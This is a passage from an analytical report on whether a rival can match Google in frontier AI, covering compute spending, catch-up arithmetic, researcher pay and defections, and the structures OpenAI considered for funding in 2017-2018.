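OpenAI had thus roughly caught up with DeepMind in compute, although the estimate for DeepMind is too wide to show which used more. Google as a whole owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but it has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with other uses, such as the systems that choose adverts. A company that wants to match DeepMind therefore needs far fewer chips than Google owns.

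These estimates are a year old, and the quantities have grown quickly. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than OpenAI was using nine months earlier, although not every TPU is for Google's own use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their spending on compute. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If it does, it will spend more on compute than the $46.5 billion Google spent on all its capex and research in 2018, which is this report's fixed yardstick for Google-scale capital. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's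 spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Alphabet's capex this year is still four or five times what either company spends on compute.

### How long it takes to catch up

If two companies' spending grows at steady rates, the time until the smaller one catches up is

years = ln(leader's spending ÷ rival's spending) ÷ ln(rival's growth factor ÷ leader's growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far ahead the leader is, and the bottom measures how quickly the rival closes the gap each year.

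As an illustration with invented growth rates, suppose that the leader spends $200 billion a year and increases that 1.5-fold annually, while a rival spends $25 billion and triples it annually. The leader initially spends eight times as much, but the ratio halves every year, so the rival matches its annual spending in three years. They spend $300 billion and $75 billion after one year, $450 billion and $225 billion after two, and $675 billion each after three.

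The answer is very sensitive to the rival's growth rate.

| Rival's yearly growth (leader grows 1.5-fold) | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 |
| 2-fold | 7.2 |
| 1.6-fold | 32 |
| 1.5-fold | never |

When the growth rates are equal, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the rival stays at the same share of the leader's spending. If the rival in the illustration tripled its spending in one year and then slowed to the leader's pace, it would remain at a quarter of the leader's budget, and the gap in dollars would still widen by half every year.

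Current growth rates cannot last long enough for Anthropic to match Google's total budget. Google's capex will grow about 2.2-fold this year if it keeps to its plan. If that rate continued, and Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from $40 billion, the two would be equal in about 2.7 years, at about $1.6 trillion a year each. Epoch AI estimates that global AI capex was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The comparison is also unfair to Anthropic, because part of Google's capex pays for machines that it rents to others.

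The supply of chips sets another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considered a case in which they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would reach about 80 per cent within five years, and they could then grow little faster than the chip industry does. A rival therefore has a few years to gain on Google by taking a larger share of the chips, and after that its position may be hard to improve.

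### Well-funded laboratories that fell short

Meta is the clearest case of a company that had the money but did not get the best model. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Much of that computing power ran the systems that choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram, but Meta's AI laboratory still had roughly 84 per cent as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's middle estimates. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute" and offered researchers very high pay.

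In May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as "spending big to try to catch up in frontier AI". Meta had not caught up by November, when Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but its best model ranked lower. Meta turned decisively towards frontier models only in late 2025, so its spending may not have had time to produce results.

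xAI had a similar experience with a smaller budget. As of mid-2026 its Grok 4 was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of, and its Colossus 2 site in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Yet by May 2026 xAI had agreed to rent the whole of its older Colossus 1 site to Anthropic. A company that believed compute was sufficient would hardly hand so much of it to a competitor, though rent of up to $15 billion a year is a good reason to do so.

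In both cases the company and its competitors had plenty of compute, so neither shows that a laboratory can do without it. They are evidence against Karpathy's suggestion that compute might be sufficient. Among laboratories that can each run the equivalent of a million H100s, something else determines which does best, and the quality of the researchers is an obvious candidate.

### Chinese laboratories and cheap imitation

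Chinese laboratories test whether a rival needs computing power on Google's scale. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 and that Epoch AI presumed had cost a fraction as much to develop. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one anybody can download and run) on Epoch's index of hacking ability was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

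The difference in resources was far larger. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much on R&D compute in the year to June 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Z.ai has probably spent more since, and its general gap may be wider than seven months because hacking is only one skill among many. But a laboratory can evidently stay within a year of the frontier on a small part of the leaders' budgets.

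Falling costs explain some of the twenty-threefold difference in spending, but far from all of it. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a follower who matches a model six and a half months later should spend about 55 per cent of what the original cost.

Imitation may explain more. A follower can read the leader's papers, listen to rumours, or learn from a product launch that something is possible. It can also question a finished model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its R&D compute budget on something other than final training runs. In the extreme case, an imitator who already knew what worked could skip nearly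 all of that and pay only the $500 million that went on the final runs.

The budgets of real followers only weakly support this idea. If followers skipped the experiments, final runs should take a much larger share of their R&D compute than they do at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is larger, but Denain and Wu found that it drops to 12.2 per cent when they leave its video model, Hailuo, out of the final runs. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu compared only three companies and drew no firm conclusion.

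### Whom published research helps

Karpathy assumed in his letter that published research would help Google most, and Google did sometimes benefit. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms for its parkour results, in which simulated bodies learned to run and jump over obstacles.

The most important borrowing was by OpenAI from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper by Google researchers, described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, seven months before Karpathy wrote. OpenAI had much less money than Google but made better use of the research Google had paid for, building its GPT models on the transformer and launching ChatGPT in 2022, before Google had a comparable product on the market.

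Karpathy also overlooked that a published method does not change the ratio between two laboratories if both can use it. Suppose Google has ten times a rival's compute and somebody publishes a method that makes training three times more efficient. Both can do three times as much training, so Google gains more in absolute terms but is still ten times ahead. The rival also saves the cost of finding the method, which matters more to the laboratory with less to spend on experiments. Publication helps Google most when a technique works only on a very large cluster, because the rival cannot use it.

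A laboratory that relies on imitation is a limited counterweight to Google. It can stop Google from keeping an advance to itself for long, but it has little influence over which advances come first. If the leading laboratories stopped publishing and guarded their models against distillation, the imitator would have to pay for its own experiments or fall further behind.

### Why high fixed costs favour large companies

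Developing a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion, so economists call it a fixed cost. If two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research, and one has a billion users while the other has 100 million, research costs $10 per user at the larger company and $100 at the smaller. The larger one can charge less, or charge the same and put the difference into a better model, which brings it more users. When this advantage is strong enough, the market can end up with a single supplier.

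In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that large economies of scale and scope could push the market for AI models towards concentration in this way. Economies of scope are savings from using one investment for several products, as Google does when it puts Gemini into Search and its cloud. Korinek and Vipra also described fierce competition among the leading companies, which was still going on two years later.

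Some features of AI make a monopoly less likely. Each extra customer uses chips and electricity, so serving more people costs more, whereas selling another copy of a computer program costs almost nothing. Inference, which means running trained models, took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Models also go out of date quickly, so a company that has spent $5 billion on one cannot rely on it for a decade, and competitors get another chance with every generation. The cost of developing a model with a given ability also keeps falling, which lets followers offer last year's quality cheaply.

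The economics seem more likely to produce a few large suppliers than a single one. The cost of staying at the frontier already excludes almost everyone, and it is still rising. Ownership is more concentrated in chips, where five companies hold 71 per cent, than in models. That may be the greater danger for a rival such as Anthropic, which rents its compute. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs".

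### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI own hardly any chips, but they now have the highest-ranked models. As of Epoch AI's 17 November report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Google's best model ranked no higher than third.

Models that rank high on the index can still be unreliable workers. When Epoch gave six models, including the top two, tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. A single release can also change the ranking. In May, Epoch had judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely unaided, but "definitely not out of the race".

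Musk was right in 2018 that a few hundred million dollars would not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend tens of billions a year on compute, but they took the lead without matching Google's whole budget. DeepMind probably had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but eleven months later Anthropic's model ranked above Google's.

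## Winning and keeping researchers

Anthropic's lead over Google with fewer chips suggests that where researchers work matters. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that recruitment was their most important consideration, because a company's output is "the vector sum of the people within it". Google, Facebook and Apple could all pay researchers more than OpenAI could. A laboratory with less money had to offer something else, such as shares that might multiply in value, more computing power for each researcher, a mission, or the freedom to publish.

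### What OpenAI paid in 2015 and 2016

In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk OpenAI's offer letter, with a salary of $175,000. On 11 December, hours before OpenAI's public announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 and asked each member to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

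The following February, Brockman listed for Musk what he knew of the market.

| Employer | Who | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000 salary, plus Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI | New recruits | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus in cash or stock |
| DeepMind | John Schulman (offer) | $250,000 in all |
| Facebook | Wojciech Zaremba (verbal offer) | about $1.25 million |
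| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch (current pay) | $800,000, much of it stock |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow (current pay) | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Apple | Candidates in general | $550,000 in cash, probably plus stock |

These are a recruiter's notes and partly hearsay. Still, the one DeepMind offer on the list was lower than OpenAI's pay, and the large sums came from Facebook and Google, mostly in stock. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, gave up nearly $1 million a year if the Facebook figure was right. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut, and he stayed at Facebook until 2023. Musk told Brockman to offer more, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

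Freedom to publish made up for some of the difference in pay. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". When Karpathy later complained that Google could copy whatever OpenAI published, he was describing a drawback of one of OpenAI's main attractions for researchers.

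### Borrowed shares

A start-up that cannot afford Google's salaries usually makes up the difference with its own shares. Granting them takes no cash, and they may be worth a fortune if the company succeeds. Staff normally earn them over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to grant, so it let new recruits take the $125,000 bonus as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX, its founders' other organisations.

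Brockman assumed that staff would wait eight years to sell the Y Combinator stock, and he discounted its value by 20 per cent for each year. A grant worth $125,000 today would then have to be worth about $745,000 after eight years ($125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸). He rounded this to $750,000 and said the number sounded "a lot more impressive", though the stock was hard to value.

Altman thought that giving researchers shares whose value was "uncorrelated to what they build" would reduce their conflicts of interest. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk objected that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". A researcher holding SpaceX shares had no financial reason to rush out a product, but a breakthrough at OpenAI would not have raised the value of those shares. The supply of shares also depended on the goodwill of Altman and Musk. OpenAI could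 offer its own equity only after it set up its capped-profit company in 2019, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment.

### Why equity came to favour Google's rivals

By 2026 Google was losing people to companies whose shares could grow faster. *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, argued that this growth potential explained the departures better than unhappiness did. Google pays its staff largely in stock, which had less room to rise because the company was already worth more than $4 trillion.

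Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. An employee who received $1 million of stock at the first valuation would have held almost $16 million at the second, or less if the company issued new shares in between. A $4 trillion company would have to reach about $63 trillion for its stock to do as well. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, so staff could turn some of their gains into cash without resigning.

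The financial attraction of joining a rival weakens as it grows. Anthropic would have to become as large as Google for someone who joined at its May valuation to make about four times their money. Its flotation in November also lets staff sell their shares on a public market once any restrictions expire, and those who joined for the shares have less reason to stay after selling them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had reportedly warned colleagues by August that more and more people were joining for money rather than the mission (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

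### Meta's offers and Google's licensing deals

In 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook) was spending heavily to become competitive in AI again, and it tried to rehire Tulloch, who had left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in its share price, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. He refused, then joined some months later for an undisclosed sum. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If that was Tulloch, the article confuses the offer he refused with the one he accepted.

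Andrew Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models. After its recruiting drive, Meta had competitive models again, though not the best one. It is hard to tell how much the recruits contributed, because Meta was also spending heavily on compute at the time.

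Google has used a different kind of deal to get people back. It pays to license a start-up's technology and hires the founders and some of their team. The start-up's shareholders receive money much as they would in a takeover, but the company remains separately owned. Google made such a deal in 2025 with Windsurf, which makes software for programmers. The best-known case is Character.AI, a chatbot company co-founded by Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Shazeer left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped to build, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). He evidently cared about releasing products to the public as well as about pay.

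About three years later, Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought him back, and he earned several hundred million dollars from his shares. He became a co-leader of Gemini but left for OpenAI about 20 months later. That is about $135 million for each month he stayed, although the payment also covered the licence and other staff. Google can easily afford deals of this size, since $2.7 billion is about 6 per cent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but this one did not keep him at the company.

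### Who moved in 2026

Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Shazeer left in the same week as John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The table lists other prominent moves reported by 凤凰网科技, 新智元 and 钛媒体.

| Month of 2026 | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Andrej Karpathy | independent work | Anthropic |
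| June | Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI |
| June | John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| June (reported) | Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | Google | Anthropic |
| July | Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI |
| August | Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues | Google | a new start-up |
| August | Barret Zoph | OpenAI | Google |
| August | Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta |

In 2018 Karpathy told Musk that only Tesla might support a rival to Google. He now works for a rival that Tesla does not own. Google lost eight of the people in the table and gained one. But the table includes only moves that made the news, so it cannot show how many researchers each laboratory keeps.

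The available figure for DeepMind is weak. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reported that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers join Anthropic. It counted Dean among those who joined Anthropic, but according to the Wall Street Journal he left to found a company, which casts doubt on the data. Even an accurate figure would describe only the researchers who left. If 5 per cent of researchers leave in a year and a quarter of them join Anthropic, DeepMind loses just over 1 per cent of its researchers to Anthropic that year.

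Money does not explain every move. Zoph gave up a possible flotation at OpenAI for Google's slower-growing stock, and Shazeer was already rich when he left. A sense of mission can also lead people to leave. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, fearing that the company and its competitors were racing to build something nobody could control.

Researchers who leave often start new laboratories, but few become counterweights. Former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with Google at the frontier. Character.AI's best-known founder returned to Google within about three years. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders in a year, and its former founders have since worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. A new laboratory takes scarce researchers from existing ones, and if it fails to grow, the largest employers can hire those researchers again.

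### Payroll against the compute bill

In Anthropic's accounts for July to September 2026, employee compensation cost $1.7 billion, according to Kabir, and compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to Sacra. Kabir gives average compensation of $106,920 a month per employee, which implies a staff of about 5,300.

It is not clear whether the $1.7 billion includes stock, but the cost of stock can be estimated from Anthropic's profit margins. Its adjusted operating margin was 15 per cent. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this figure excludes stock pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

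1. Fifteen per cent of $16.96 billion in revenue is an adjusted profit of $2.54 billion.
2. Anthropic actually made an operating loss of $0.57 billion, so the costs left out came to $3.11 billion.
3. Taking away the $2 billion for donations leaves about $1.1 billion of stock pay.

Staff therefore cost $1.7 billion if that figure already includes stock, and about $2.8 billion if it does not. Compute cost between 3.5 and 5.8 times as much. Halving everyone's pay would have let Anthropic buy only 9 to 14 per cent more computing power. The $5 billion of compute that Anthropic rented on short-term contracts cost more than its whole staff. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had to rent this compute at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

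Compute is therefore the tighter limit on Anthropic's budget. In 2017, by contrast, if OpenAI's 40 or so people each cost $300,000 a year, its payroll was about $12 million, the same as the top of the price range for the 5,000 GPUs Sutskever wanted. OpenAI's application to list its shares was confidential, so it has not published accounts that would allow the same comparison for 2026.

Huge compute bills also help explain the huge offers to a few researchers. Suppose that a laboratory spends $25 billion a year on research compute, and one person finds a way to get the same results with 1 per cent less. That saves $250 million a year, enough to cover a $1.5 billion pay package in six years. In a laboratory that spends $25 million a year, the same discovery saves only $250,000. A company that spends more on chips can therefore afford to pay more for somebody who uses them well, but it may still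 fail to hire that person, as Meta did when Tulloch turned down its first offer.

### Whether AI can do the researchers' work

A rival would need fewer people with scarce skills if its models could do their work. The strongest evidence that this is starting to happen comes from Anthropic. It merges more than 80 per cent of its production code through Claude, and its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, according to PitchBook's investment research note *Anthropic* (2026). Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its November prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes its warning that it will lose to competitors if it does not succeed.

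Eight times as much code can yield much less than eight times as much research. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56 of a week. The researcher is then about 1.8 times as productive, and most of the remaining time goes to deciding what to try and interpreting the results. The extra code may also be less useful than the code engineers would have written anyway.

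The best contrary evidence is Epoch AI's finding that no model it tested could do its staff's work well enough. The laboratories' hiring supports the same conclusion. OpenAI recruited Weng to lead its research on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic kept recruiting famous scientists while most of its code already passed through Claude. For now, AI seems to let researchers do more without reducing demand for the best of them.

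If models eventually replace researchers, Google could benefit. A laboratory's research would then depend on how many copies of a good model it could run, and Google owns more chips than anyone else. But a rival with a better model could use it in its own research before selling it to others.

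## The structures considered in 2018 and what became of them

OpenAI needed money for chips and researchers, and from autumn 2017 to spring 2018 its founders looked for a legal form that would let them raise it. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report on the 2026 trial, traces the discussion to August 2017, when OpenAI's software beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that Musk was impressed and told them right afterwards to find far more capital. Sutskever told jurors the money was needed because "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer."

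Brockman ranked the options on 6 November 2017 in private notes that OpenAI later published. His first choice, if the founders could agree on who controlled it, was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. His second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was for him and Sutskever to quit and start again. He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

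### Donations

Donors receive no shares and expect no repayment, so a laboratory funded by gifts answers only to its own board, but it is difficult to raise enough this way. Of the $1 billion that OpenAI announced in 2015, it received $137 million in cash, or about 14 per cent, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk gave $38 million of that, according to AP. Cloud companies also gave computing credits and discounts, worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. At face value, Google's contribution was therefore larger than Musk's, even though OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google.

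The founders disagreed about how much more they could raise. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Altman also mentioned a possible $100 million from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who disliked the idea of a for-profit and had not firmly committed. Musk was more pessimistic. According to Brockman's notes of their conversation that November, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash and predicted that donors who saw a $10 billion figure would "run to the hills".

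Musk's share of the cash eventually fell below a third, so others must have given much more after that conversation. But Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed up to $150 million for 2018 alone, more than all the cash it ever received in donations.

Relying on a few donors also gave those donors power. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during the 2017 negotiations, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. Musk then asked for two more board seats and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not leave for some time. They never agreed, partly because they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money.

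Nonprofit AI laboratories still work with sums of this size. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, one of the best funded, announced $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia in August 2025. LawZero, the safety laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded that year, started with about $30 million. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day, so the Allen Institute's five-year funding would cover a little over 26 hours of that spending.

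### A sale of digital tokens

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a company sells digital tokens to the public. In March 2018, Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and OpenAI, described OpenAI's version as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". Buyers would pay immediately and receive computing power later.

The surviving emails do not give the terms, but a hypothetical example shows why a token sale was attractive. Suppose OpenAI had sold a billion tokens at $1, each good for one hour on one of its chips. If better hardware had cut the cost of an hour to 30 cents by the time buyers claimed it, OpenAI would have had $700 million left for its own research. But it would also have owed the buyers a billion hours of computing, even if its own researchers needed the chips.

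According to OpenAI, a for-profit subsidiary would have issued the tokens. Token holders do not usually vote, so the plan might have raised money without reopening the dispute over control. But its target of $10 billion was very ambitious. The largest token sale of the period, for a blockchain project called EOS, raised about $4 billion over the year to June 2018. The sale would also have raised money only once, and OpenAI would have had to persuade the public to buy again when that money ran out.

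Altman warned Musk by email on 21 January 2018 that members of the safety team had many concerns about the sale and its "possible unintended effects in the future", but he didn't specify those effects. Ten days later Musk withdrew his support, writing that the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI" and everyone associated with it. Brockman replied that his side had been moving towards the same view.

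Musk still had a low opinion of the method at the trial. Kubinec (2026), in *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin*, reports that when a question about OpenAI's plan came up, Musk testified that some cryptocurrencies had merit "but most of them are scams". Many of the era's projects collapsed soon after raising money. The messaging company Telegram, which had raised $1.7 billion from tokens in early 2018, agreed in 2020 to return more than $1.2 billion after American regulators sued it for selling unregistered securities. OpenAI would have run the same legal risk with a sale nearly six times as large.

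### Returns with a ceiling

By late March 2018 Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the sum invested. He told Zilis that four or five large companies were interested, and she had the impression that they would accept the cap to get access to OpenAI's work. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it set the cap for its first investors at 100 times instead, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

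An investor received the value of the stake or the cap, whichever was lower. For a $10 million stake, the two versions compare as follows.

| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor, 50-fold cap | Nonprofit, 50-fold cap | Investor, 100-fold cap | Nonprofit, 100-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | $400 million | nothing |
| $800 million | $500 million | $300 million | $800 million | nothing |
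| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in a 2022 message, published by OpenAI, that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", a condition few investors have ever accepted.

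Some investors accepted it at first. The company raised over $100 million in its opening round in 2019 and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Within a few months it had raised several times as much as the nonprofit had received in cash donations. But OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more, so it built its first product. Karpathy had foreseen this pressure from investors and expected a product to distract from research, but after 2022 revenue from ChatGPT also helped pay for that research.

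In December 2024 OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness" in return for the amount of capital it now needed. Investors in its two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if the company did not loosen the nonprofit's control by certain dates. Altman gave a different reason in May 2025. He wrote that the profit cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that many strong companies were competing.

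OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation with uncapped shares, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation would receive more shares if the company's valuation reached a milestone. He also wrote that it would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated over the plan for nearly a year.

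Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that the old caps would have let investors and staff collect $1 trillion in total, and that the Foundation now owns a quarter of the company.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $125 billion |
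| $1.33 trillion | $333 billion | $333 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $1 trillion |

In this example the Foundation is better off below $1.33 trillion and worse off above it. The $1 trillion is hypothetical, because OpenAI has never published the caps for all its investors. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit previously held most of the claim on future profits, and in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* he put its loss at more than $250 billion. His figure depends on how likely he judged the highest outcomes to be, and nobody can check that judgement yet.

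Lawyers who campaigned against the plan reviewed its first months in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update. They valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion and acknowledged that owning shares lets it spend sooner. But the Foundation planned to spend only about $1 billion in its first year of grant-making, or half a per cent of that value, whereas American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 per cent.

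The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. But in September Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who was not also on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

### Tesla as a cash cow

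Musk's alternative was to put OpenAI inside Tesla. OpenAI recalls that he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would then grow exponentially. He also considered giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board, which Zilis testified was "on the table" around late 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told*, 2026).

OpenAI's founders already had some experience of working for Tesla. In early 2017 Musk asked them to send people to help repair Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and a colleague spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy. In September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns did not match OpenAI's mission. In November Sutskever said he did not want to be locked into something that only Tesla could provide.

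Karpathy expected the second stage of his plan, a working self-driving system, in two to three years, or by early 2021 at the latest. He thought it could raise Tesla's market value, apparently into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Tesla missed that date by years. In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. In October 2020 the company gave selected owners a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which they had to supervise constantly. It did not start a paid robotaxi service until June 2025, when a small fleet began driving in Austin with a Tesla employee in each car.

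Tesla still made money, mostly by selling cars. These figures are from its annual accounts.

| $ billion | Net income | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 2019 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 2021 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
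| 2025 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Tesla had no free cash flow in 2018, so even the first billion-dollar budget would have had to come from its reserves, lenders or shareholders. Its free cash flow over all eight years totalled about $31 billion, less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Tesla could have afforded a billion dollars a year from 2019, but not tens of billions. Tesla also spent modestly on AI by Google's standards. In January 2025, its finance chief put AI-related capital expenditure to date at about $5 billion, a fifth of Google's total capital expenditure in 2018.

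Tesla's market value rose as Karpathy had forecast, passing $100 billion in January 2020 and $1 trillion in October 2021, but without the self-driving system he thought would take it there. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 5 per cent of itself. Tesla raised roughly $12 billion from share sales in 2020, and Musk had boasted to Brockman in 2017 that he could raise $1 billion for the company in a week. Tesla might therefore have paid for a large laboratory by selling shares instead of using profits from self-driving cars. Its shareholders would have had to accept the company spending several times its free cash flow on research that might not help it sell cars.

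### Microsoft and OpenAI

Karpathy expected partnerships with other companies to fail because their cultures would not fit OpenAI's. He did not mention Microsoft, which had been supplying OpenAI with cheap computing since 2016.

Microsoft's first offer to OpenAI, in September 2016, was $60 million worth of cloud computing over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would have had to test Microsoft's AI software, "evangelize" its cloud to other developers and pay the full $10 million even if it used less. Musk wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous. He preferred spare computing time with no contract, so that either side could end the arrangement whenever it liked. OpenAI's researchers wanted more certainty. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotional duties and gave both sides the right to end the deal at any time.

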